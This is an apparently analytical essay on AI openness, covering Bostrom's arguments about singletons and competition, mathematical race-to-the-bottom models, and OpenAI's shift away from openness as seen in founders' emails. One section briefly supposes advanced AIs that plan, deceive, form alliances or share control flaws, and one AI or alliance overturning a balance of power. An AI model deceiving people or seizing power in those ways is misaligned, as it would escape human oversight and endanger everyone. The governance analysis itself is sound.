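This matters when there are many small groups. In one example, there is a team of ten and a hundred people working alone. If they all keep their work secret, the team has a 25 percent chance of building the AI, and the chance that any of the hundred does so is about 8 percent. If they all publish, one of the hundred adds the last idea in ten cases out of eleven.

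The founders recommended openness as protection against a small group taking control. But openness makes that outcome more likely if the last missing idea is enough to set off an intelligence explosion on computers that people already own. Sutskever's opinion in February 2016, that AI lacked ideas more than it lacked computers, points towards this case. The model leaves out computing power, though, and the person with the last idea may need a large company's computers to use it. Bostrom did not know whether hardware or ideas would be scarce, so he did not say whether openness would strengthen or weaken existing powers.

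### A world with nobody in charge

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a dictator or a democratic world government, so a singleton is different from a small group taking control. A singleton can solve problems that need everyone's cooperation, such as enforcing a ban on a weapon. Bostrom thought openness made a singleton less likely and that this might be a serious loss.

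Bostrom's main reason was that attack might become much easier than defence. He imagined a cheap engineered microorganism that could devastate the natural environment, with no affordable protection against it. If many independent actors could make it, one of them would eventually release it by accident, in a war, as part of a blackmail scheme or because they wanted the world to end. In his slides, he called the general idea the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that at some level of technology, any small group of reasonably competent people could destroy the world. If AI takes humanity to that level, sharing it widely would give many more people the means to do so.

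Bostrom also worried about digital minds. If software can do a person's job, its owner gains by making more copies until the last one, working as hard as it can, earns only what it costs to run. If the copies can suffer, they could do so on an enormous scale. A country that protected them by law might lose the business to another country, since software can move across borders much more easily than people can.

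Nobody can yet check these predictions. Defence might keep up with attack, digital workers might feel nothing, and a singleton could make a terrible mistake that nobody outside it would be strong enough to correct. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that the political effects of closer competition seemed bad on balance for someone trying to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's future. He welcomed the lower chance that a small group would take all the benefits, but thought that the lower chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic". That judgement depends heavily on how likely one thinks attack is to beat defence.

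### Whether many AIs would restrain one another

Bostrom also considered the founders' hope that many AIs of similar strength would keep a bad one in check, and called it "quite problematic" as an argument for openness.

His first reason was that AIs might restrain one another without protecting people. Modern humans long competed among themselves, but this did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them.

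The AIs might also all fail in the same way. If they are copies of one design, or small variations on it, they may share a flaw in their controls. Openness could make this more likely, because laboratories that can use each other's code have less reason to write their own.

Suppose there are ten AIs, each with a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw. If ten laboratories designed them independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one has the flaw, but only one chance in ten billion that all ten do. There would almost certainly be sound AIs to oppose the faulty ones. If all ten are copies, there is a 90 percent chance that none has the flaw and a 10 percent chance that all do. Copying makes a failure less likely, but when one happens it leaves no sound AI to help, which was the purpose of having many AIs.

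AIs may also cause a disaster by reacting to each other. Bostrom gave the example of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, with automated trading contributing to the fall. Those trading programs were very simple compared with the AIs he had in mind, which could plan, deceive and form alliances. Even if a balance among such AIs protected people for a time, one AI or alliance could end it through a technological breakthrough.

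Bostrom suggested that if having many AIs is safer, it might be better for one developer to make them all, because that developer could deliberately give them equal strength. These AIs would probably be more alike than AIs from separate laboratories. But openness would make the separate laboratories' AIs more alike too, so he could not tell whether openness would lead to a more varied set of AIs.

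He also described conditions under which the founders could be right. One is that AIs with the same design would still restrain one another as long as they had different goals. Separate developers would naturally give their AIs different goals, whereas a single developer has little reason to build an AI that works against that developer's interests. If no AI or alliance were strong enough to take over, the AIs might compete to offer people good terms, as companies compete for customers.

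Companies, however, compete under laws that a state enforces. Bostrom thought that without a state strong enough to police the AIs, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to stay safe by siding with a strong coalition of larger states. Publishing code does not create a state that strong, and it may make the AIs more likely to fail together, though Bostrom did not prove that mutual restraint would fail.

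### Outside scrutiny and shared gains

Openness also has a safety advantage, because it lets outside experts help find an AI's faults. But Bostrom pointed out that it lets them help make the AI more powerful too. Openness therefore shifts the balance toward safety only if outside help benefits safety more than capability.

Bostrom thought this was possible. It is easy to see when an AI fails at a task, but its developers can go on believing it is safe until something goes wrong. Outsiders with less invested in the project may be more willing to doubt it. He compared this with a dispute over experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily for study. Flu researchers were closest to the work, while epidemiologists, from a neighbouring field, brought an outside view on whether it should continue.

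Outsiders may also have better motives. Everyone benefits from safety, but the developer gets much of the profit from a more capable AI, so outside researchers and their funders might spend a larger share of their effort on safety than the developer would. But Bostrom noted that they might prefer to work on capability because it was more fun or a better way to show their skill. An exceptionally careful laboratory might also become less careful if it let everyone take part. He warned that most groups would consider themselves exceptionally careful whether they were or not, so they could easily use this argument as an excuse for secrecy.

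Later work suggests that outside scrutiny may help less in AI than in other software. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on AI publication, examined the comparison with computer security that AI researchers had relied on in a 2019 debate about language models, and concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI. A laboratory can also get outside scrutiny without publishing everything. Bostrom recommended that developers let external researchers contribute to safety work where this wouldn't reveal too much sensitive information.

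An open project might also produce a different kind of AI. Bostrom compared some open-source projects to coral reefs, which grow through many small additions. Contributors to such a project may keep improving a mediocre design and never look for a better one. Loosely connected groups may also build systems from separate parts, which could matter for controlling them. He thought these effects were too uncertain to be given much weight.

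A laboratory can also be open about what its AI can do without explaining how it works. This would help the public and governments prepare, and Bostrom thought it would also help a government see when and where to take over a leading project. Publishing the code would make a takeover harder, because the work would spread to more countries and leave less for any one government to seize.

The remaining argument for openness is that people have less reason to race if they will share in the gains whoever wins. For example, two evenly matched laboratories might compete for a prize worth 100. If one skips its safety tests, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent, but the chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing rises from 5 to 10 percent.

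| Invented example | Expected gain with tests | Expected gain without tests |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps everything | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 | 0.90 × 60 = 54 |
| The laboratories split the prize equally | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 | 0.90 × 50 = 45 |

A selfish laboratory therefore skips the tests if the winner keeps everything and does them if the prize is shared.

Bostrom thought present openness might create such an expectation, either by becoming customary or through commitments that developers could not easily abandon. But lasting openness would also keep the race close, leaving developers with less time to spare even though they had less reason to hurry. He did not say which effect would be larger.

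Bostrom suggested that developers could share gains without sharing code by owning one another's stock, carrying out joint research or pledging to work together. He developed the idea of shared ownership further in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which proposed that people and governments around the world be free to buy shares in the companies building general AI. He hoped, among other things, that rivals who could own part of the winner would be less willing to run a risky race.

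### Openness that a developer can withdraw

The case for openness thus depends on what a developer shares, as far as it can reveal one thing without giving away another.

| What the developer shares | Effect on the control problem | Effect on the political problem |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific findings and source code | Rivals get closer, so a leader has less room to pause or accept a slower AI. Outsiders can help find faults. The harm is smaller while advanced AI is far away. | A small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits, but a singleton is also less likely. Existing powers gain if hardware is scarce and may lose if ideas are. |
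| Data | Much the same as for code, though many data sets are useful for only one application. | Much the same as for code, with privacy as an added concern. |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, unless they reveal too much about how to build a more capable AI. | Bostrom identified no separate effect. |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed. People can predict risks and prepare for them, but developers may race harder. | Probably good, because more people can plan ahead. A government can also take over a project more easily. |
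| Values, goals and governance | Good. Rivals who trust a project feel less pressure to cut corners. | Good. Projects with widely shared goals can attract more support. |

Bostrom did not discuss trained weights separately. Releasing them would have much the same effects as releasing code, but would do more to close the gap between developers.

Bostrom was most confident about sharing safety methods and goals. His view on sharing science and code depended on how far away advanced AI was. If it is still far away, what a laboratory publishes now will probably have spread everywhere by the final stage of development anyway, so publishing it does little to shorten anyone's lead then. The laboratory could therefore follow the plan in Sutskever's email of January 2016 and stop sharing later.

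But a laboratory that can stop sharing when AI becomes dangerous can also stop when AI becomes valuable, and the two may happen together. People wanted openness largely to prevent a monopoly, and Bostrom concluded that a policy the laboratory can reverse "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". Others could rely on an irreversible policy, but it might later require the laboratory to publish something that lets a careless rival cause a disaster. The laboratory can avoid this by keeping the right to stop, but then others must trust its promise to share the benefits. The founders' sincerity does not solve the problem, because rivals cannot see it and the founders may not always be in charge.

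Early openness still spreads useful techniques, and Bostrom thought that even people who opposed openness near the end might favour it at the beginning. He cautioned that it may be easier to go from closed to open than from open to closed, since nobody can take back what they have published. If so, a laboratory that starts open gives up an option it might later want.

In his slides, Bostrom recommended "openness for now". He wanted the leading groups to prepare to coordinate or pool their research, and to develop the ability to withhold science and algorithms until it was safe to share them. He also wanted them to commit credibly to sharing the benefits and influence. This commitment would replace a promise to publish, and a developer could keep it without giving anyone dangerous designs.

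Such a promise is credible only if somebody can enforce it after the developer has become very powerful. Shareholders depend on the courts, which the owner of a superintelligence might be able to ignore. In his 2025 proposal, Bostrom relied on property rights being well established and argued that powerful people would defend them if they owned shares themselves. That may be more reliable than a laboratory's promise, but nobody has tested it against a company with a superhuman AI.

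In the Financial Times interview, Bostrom had doubted that OpenAI's free flow of information was obviously a virtue. According to Thornhill, he thought OpenAI's main strength was being a non-profit that aimed to benefit everyone. Non-profit status limits who can profit from a laboratory's work, even if the laboratory publishes nothing, but the public can rely on that status only to the extent that it is hard to change.

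## A mathematical model of how closer competition reduces safety

Bostrom helped develop a mathematical version of his argument that a short lead leaves less room for caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a developer would give up to finish first. It was written as a report two years before OpenAI was founded and became a journal article in 2016. The model has no variable for openness, but sharing would change several of its quantities.

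### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. For example, a team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.7 scores 0.2. It loses to a team with a capability of only 0.6 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.3.

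The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

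### How much safety a lead can buy

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, the follower can expect a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. To win instead, it has to make up the gap by being less careful than the leader, which means a safety level just under *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning is then also just under *s* − Δ. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

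*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would overtake it. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − min(1, Δ/*e*).

Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6. If publishing its code shrinks that lead to 0.2, the risk doubles. But sharing might also make each team less afraid of the other's success.

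| Invented example | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Sharing only shortens the lead | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Sharing also reduces enmity | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

Openness can thus raise the risk by shrinking the lead and lower it by reducing enmity. In this example it cuts the lead to a third, so it makes the race safer only if it cuts enmity to less than a third of its original level. Armstrong and colleagues listed "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust and merging projects, but they did not work out how sharing would affect the lead. If sharing eliminates the lead, the leader's safety falls to zero unless enmity is also zero.

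A team's enmity toward a rival depends on how well the team would do if the rival won. Code or papers that the rival published beforehand would guarantee the team nothing, so publishing is not an obvious way to reduce enmity. A promise to share the benefits would reduce enmity without shortening anyone's lead, if rivals believed it.

The model's more alarming results also depend on high enmity, which may be uncommon. If disaster means human extinction, a team with an enmity of 1 considers a competitor building a safe AI to be as bad as everyone dying. At an enmity of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. Musk's fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" suggests that at least one of OpenAI's founders had an enmity well above 0.1. A company's enmity may also be high even if its staff bear their rivals no ill will, because a company that cares only about its own profits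 loses them whether a rival wins or a disaster happens.

### More teams, and more knowledge of one another

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's.

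If none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1. When everyone's capability is public, the leader follows the Δ/*e* rule. The paper's formulas give these average risks for a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
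|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk. With public knowledge, the average gap in capability between the top two of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so the leaders tend to be closer together when there are more teams. If publication lets more developers reach the front, it therefore adds to the danger even if enmity stays the same. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. In such a race, with µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five.

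*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry whose total resources stay fixed as the number of firms grows. More firms still mean less safety in the model, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching general AI to leave them worse off.

More surprisingly, the race is safest in every row of the table when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Teams that know they are weak have a reason to gamble, and so do teams that know a rival is close behind. A laboratory that announced its progress could therefore make the race more dangerous even if it revealed nothing about how its AI worked. Public knowledge of every team's capability is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own for two bitter rivals when skill matters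 a lot, but less dangerous when enmity is lower and skill matters less.

### When luck decides part of the race

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves a good deal of luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added a number called decisiveness for how reliably the better score wins. A team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73 percent when it is 5, and 98 percent when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, their model gives the Δ/*e* rule again.

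Cutting corners achieves less when luck matters more, so races with low decisiveness are usually safer. Luck also weakens the case against public knowledge. In simulations with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that, public knowledge mainly let teams that were far apart find this out and compete less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated the harm from secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the Americans hurried to catch up. By 1961, when they learned of their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the Americans also hurried in response to public knowledge, after the launch of Sputnik in 1957. The model fits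 both cases because it predicts that public knowledge calms rivals who are far apart and alarms those who are close. The cases therefore illustrate the model but don't test it, particularly as Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them.

The result gives some support for announcing progress early, when research is uncertain, and disclosing less near the end. It doesn't settle whether to publish code, because Emery-Xu and colleagues varied what teams knew about each other's capabilities and left the capabilities unchanged.

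They also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each team then benefits less from its own caution, and the risk rises. This is closer to Scott Alexander's fear about published AI, in which Dr. Amoral can do harm without winning the race.

### Regulators, accidents and rivals who respond

In the 2013 model, safety only prevents disaster, and it always slows development. Readers in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, suggested that the model should include a government regulator, and that developers would need some kinds of safety to make AI work well. For instance, a company has a commercial reason to stop its AI from misunderstanding customers, and would do so in any race. The model applies better to precautions that customers never notice, such as several extra months of testing for rare failures.

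A simple regulator is easy to add to the model. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, so that the risk is 80 percent without regulation. If a regulator enforces a minimum safety level of 0.5, the leader can choose 0.7, because the follower would have to go below 0.5 to undercut it. The risk then falls to 30 percent. The leader ends up safer than the law requires because it can use its whole lead for extra precautions. Sharing would still shorten that lead, but even with no lead at all, the risk would be 50 percent instead of 100. The regulator would have to be able to measure safety and enforce the minimum on every serious competitor.

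The model also allows only one attempt, with no small accidents to learn from, which suits a hard takeoff. If AI improves slowly, a company may prefer to let a competitor go first and learn from its mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) examined this possibility in *AI Safety and Competition*. They found that firms might deploy too early in order to be first or wait too long in order to learn, and that a race to the bottom was more likely when the firms' technologies were similar. Bostrom had suggested that openness would make AIs more alike, so sharing could also increase the pressure to hurry in this way.

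Real developers can also watch one another and change course. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, as the follower does in the 2013 model. But players also took account of their opponent's earlier choices, which a single-round model cannot include. A game with modest stakes is weak evidence about what a company would do with billions of dollars at risk, but it suggests that caution can depend on seeing that the other side is cautious.

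Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader stops at some point and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. In between, the firms may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. In this model, unlike the 2013 one, where ignorance was safest, secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

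In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes firms more careful because both earn profits throughout and would lose them in a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner gets nearly everything. A player suffers the same harm from a catastrophe whether it races or waits, so that harm doesn't affect its decision, and even an enormous risk deters nobody. The two remedies in this model are sharing the prize and making developers liable for harm. The model is closer to the 2013 model at high enmity, although in the 2013 model a worse disaster does encourage caution, because it makes a rival's success look better by comparison.

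### When a smaller gap is safer

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of competition between states, a smaller gap can either raise or lower the risk. A moderately hostile country that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But if the rivals are extremely hostile, the risk can fall as the gap closes. A plausible reason is that a desperate country that is far behind will use a technology before it has learned to use it safely.

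A leader might also trade its knowledge for a rival's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize is large, whether this bargain can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap between them. This is quite different from OpenAI's 2015 promise, because the leader chooses what to share and gets something for it. A laboratory that had already shared everything could not make such a bargain.

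### Models with open release

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains the most favourable result for openness. In its model, laboratories choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research, but a laboratory that slows down alone may lose the commercial prize. Each laboratory also bears only part of the risk its speed creates, since a catastrophe would ruin its competitors too.

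In Gan's example, three laboratories racing each other spend half their computing power on capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

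Gan found that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule even without the rule. None could get ahead of the others, so hurrying would not help any of them win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance the whole field, so each would face the full risk of that advance.

This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which the outcome is worst when teams share everything and none has a lead. The two cases differ in what teams can keep to themselves. In the 2013 model, even if teams have identical capabilities, one that cuts its safety finishes first and keeps the advantage. In Gan's ideal case, a laboratory that hurries has to give away whatever it gains by hurrying. Openness that lets rivals catch up but keep their last steps secret could therefore be more dangerous than either secrecy or complete openness.

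Such complete openness would be hard to achieve. Gan pointed out that in practice laboratories release work late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Under the example's assumptions, a laboratory with a six-month head start would be favored by about 1.6 to 1 over an otherwise equal competitor, so even a modest delay restores some of the reason to race. OpenAI's 2015 terms also allowed others to use its work without publishing their improvements.

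The percentages are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from someone else's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the common rule would reduce it to about 4 percent. The model also leaves out the benefits customers would lose by waiting and assumes the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists.

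A laboratory that has finished a model faces a different decision, because releasing the weights can help people who were never in the race. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compared how quickly different groups could get a similar model elsewhere if the laboratory kept its own private. In the baseline example, well-equipped attackers would need about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders about 1.43. After one year, 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still lack such a model, so release would help a larger share of the defenders. This comparison helps make Altman's hope that many good users would contain a few bad ones more precise. But release would also help casual wrongdoers who had no other way to get such a model, and nobody could recall the weights afterwards. Commey found that the best policy could be immediate release, controlled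 access or an early copy for defenders, depending on the numbers used.

None of these models explains why a developer would choose to be open. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, treated that choice as part of the race. In their model, each developer wants the largest possible lead over its best competitor, or the smallest possible gap if it is behind. A developer that opens its work gets outside improvements and a better reputation, which helps with recruitment, but it also helps its competitors. Opening improves its position if it gains more than its best competitor does.

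Suppose one laboratory has a score of 50 and the leader has 100. If opening its work adds 10 to the smaller laboratory's score and 4 to the leader's, the gap narrows from 50 to 44, so the smaller laboratory should share. If the leader opened its work, it might gain 3 and give its competitor 8, which would reduce its lead to 45, so it should stay closed. Mladenovic and colleagues concluded that developers who are well behind have the most reason to share, because they have little to teach the leaders. Their model leaves out safety, but the incentive they describe fits OpenAI's position in 2015, when it was far behind Google and needed recruits. OpenAI would have less reason to share as it caught up.

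## OpenAI's retreat from openness, 2017–2023

By January 2016, OpenAI's founders had privately agreed to share less as they got closer to building AI. Over the next seven years, the company stopped releasing its best models and eventually stopped explaining how it made them. Of the several reasons it gave, the price of computers was the first to become a concern.

### The price of competing with Google

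In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that ideas mattered more than massive computer clusters. He had changed his mind by 12 June 2017, when he sent Musk an update that OpenAI (2024) later published in response to Musk's lawsuit. He explained that a large cluster used to let its owner run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university laboratory could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors to run one experiment 100 times as large as a single machine could handle. Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly. He thought the smallest cluster that could compete had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

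OpenAI was then training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores, even for a simplified version with one player on each side. In July Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000. He thought the field still lacked key ideas, but that researchers would find them once they had fast enough machines. He believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

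This weakened the founders' hope that free release would produce many AIs of similar strength, since Google had far more computers than OpenAI. In response, Sutskever wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", which would also have conflicted with that hope. He thought that exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a start-up, would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors.

OpenAI's openness was also helping DeepMind, the rival it feared most. On 20 July, in a list of OpenAI's recent successes, Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to produce its "parkour" results. The next day Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely. In the published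 part of his plan, which does not mention sharing anything, he proposed that OpenAI remain a non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company making both AI and hardware in 2018, and later turn into a government project.

### An "AGI dictatorship" inside OpenAI

In August 2017, OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk called this the "triggering event" for the next step, and the founders spent six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company.

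Musk disagreed with Brockman and Sutskever about control. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes notes by Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. On 28 August she reported that Brockman and Sutskever had one demand they would not give up, an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk's control for two or three years if a guarantee spread power afterwards. Musk found this "very annoying". In September Zilis told Brockman that Musk seemed unwilling to take less than 50 to 60 percent of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of 16 he expected about a quarter of the influence, the least he was comfortable with.

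On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had nearly made a mistake. The proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while saying he hated the job. He had told them they would be protected because they could leave. They replied that once a company was close to AGI, the company would matter more than anyone who left.

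They then used Musk's own fear to argue against his proposal. Like him, they worried that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so they thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when other structures were possible. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they were thinking about the money they might make.

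In 2015 the founders had presented concentrated power mainly as a danger from Google. Here two of them accepted that the danger also applied to OpenAI and to people they liked and wanted to work with. They sought protection through shares, board seats and guarantees, and did not suggest in their email that publishing the technology would stop Musk from becoming a dictator. By then they had good reason to doubt that it would, since few people could have afforded the computers needed to use what OpenAI published.

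Musk answered nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He told them to start their own company or continue as a non-profit, and refused to give more money until they committed to stay. Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

OpenAI still had to pay for computers. Zilis said that Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Some donors preferred the non-profit. Altman told Zilis that "Holden" was annoyed by the plan for a company and might give more if OpenAI dropped it. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes this to be Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Altman also looked into selling a cryptocurrency. OpenAI's safety staff had many concerns about the idea, and Musk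 refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

On 31 January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". That night Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, sent him the clearest private argument against openness in the published emails. Karpathy suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. He argued that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that any large company could copy a new one from a paper almost immediately. A laboratory that could not seriously compete with Google but still did its research in the open might therefore be "making things worse" by helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and said Karpathy was exactly right.

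Scott Alexander had argued that openness would help the most careless developer, while Karpathy argued that it would help the strongest. By his reasoning, openness defeated the founders' purpose even if nobody ever built a misaligned AI. Karpathy and Musk had an interest in this conclusion, since both wanted OpenAI to attach itself to Tesla. But the argument does not depend on the Tesla proposal, and DeepMind's use of OpenAI's algorithm was an example of what Karpathy described.

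Brockman drew a different lesson the same night, calling the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he thought OpenAI should do its best to remain a non-profit, work more on the control problem, and keep other developers "honest and open via leading by example". "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. Musk left the board in February. OpenAI said Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest, Fortune (2019) reported. He also reduced his funding.

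### What the Charter promised

In April 2018 OpenAI published its conditions for openness in the Charter, a short statement of principles. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier, and Musk had replied, "Sounds fine."

In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This was close to what Sutskever had written privately in January 2016, and to Bostrom's advice to treat different kinds of information differently. But the Charter gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less. It didn't mention recruitment, which had been Sutskever's reason for sharing, or the fear of helping Google, which Karpathy had raised nine weeks before.

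In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The Charter relied on OpenAI's own restraint to prevent concentrated power, whereas Musk's draft announcement of December 2015 had relied on spreading the technology. The word "unduly" also left OpenAI to decide how much concentration was too much.

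OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

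Suppose a careful laboratory is six months ahead of OpenAI and 18 months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI stops competing and helps, that laboratory has 18 months to spend on safety instead of six. The promise therefore answers the critics' worry about short leads more directly than anything OpenAI said in 2015, and does so without giving dangerous designs to the public.

The Charter's promise to stop competing with a value-aligned rival had two weaknesses. First, OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned, and seven months earlier its leaders had told one another that the head of DeepMind, the most likely candidate, might become a dictator. Second, laboratories that published less would find it harder to estimate one another's chances of success. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, which gave it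 a continuing reason to compete. No rival had taken up the offer by the time Altman (2026) set out a new list of commitments in *Our principles*. He expected periods of collaboration with other AGI projects but did not repeat the promise to stop competing.

### A company with capped profits

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a company, OpenAI LP, to raise the billions of dollars it now expected to need. Fortune pointed out that rival laboratories often belonged to companies with large cloud computing businesses, and so did not have to pay market rates for computers.

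Investors and employees could receive a share of the company's profits, up to a limit. For the first investors this was 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost money.

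Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, compared the cap to the return from investing early in a very good start-up, though not one of the most successful ever. The cap was so high that it would take effect only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, but that was the case the founders had always worried about, in which one organisation owns AGI and most of the wealth it creates. The cap was an attempt to share the benefits of AI without sharing the science, which is how Sutskever had defined the "Open" in OpenAI.

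The new structure gave investors and most of the staff a financial reason to prefer secrecy, though it did not require OpenAI to keep anything secret. The founders had tried to avoid such an incentive by making OpenAI a pure non-profit. OpenAI played down the financial incentive in its announcement, writing that it was focusing exclusively on new technologies, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. The draft that Altman sent Musk five days earlier had made an exception for "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing". OpenAI removed those words before publication, and licensed its best model to Microsoft 18 months later.

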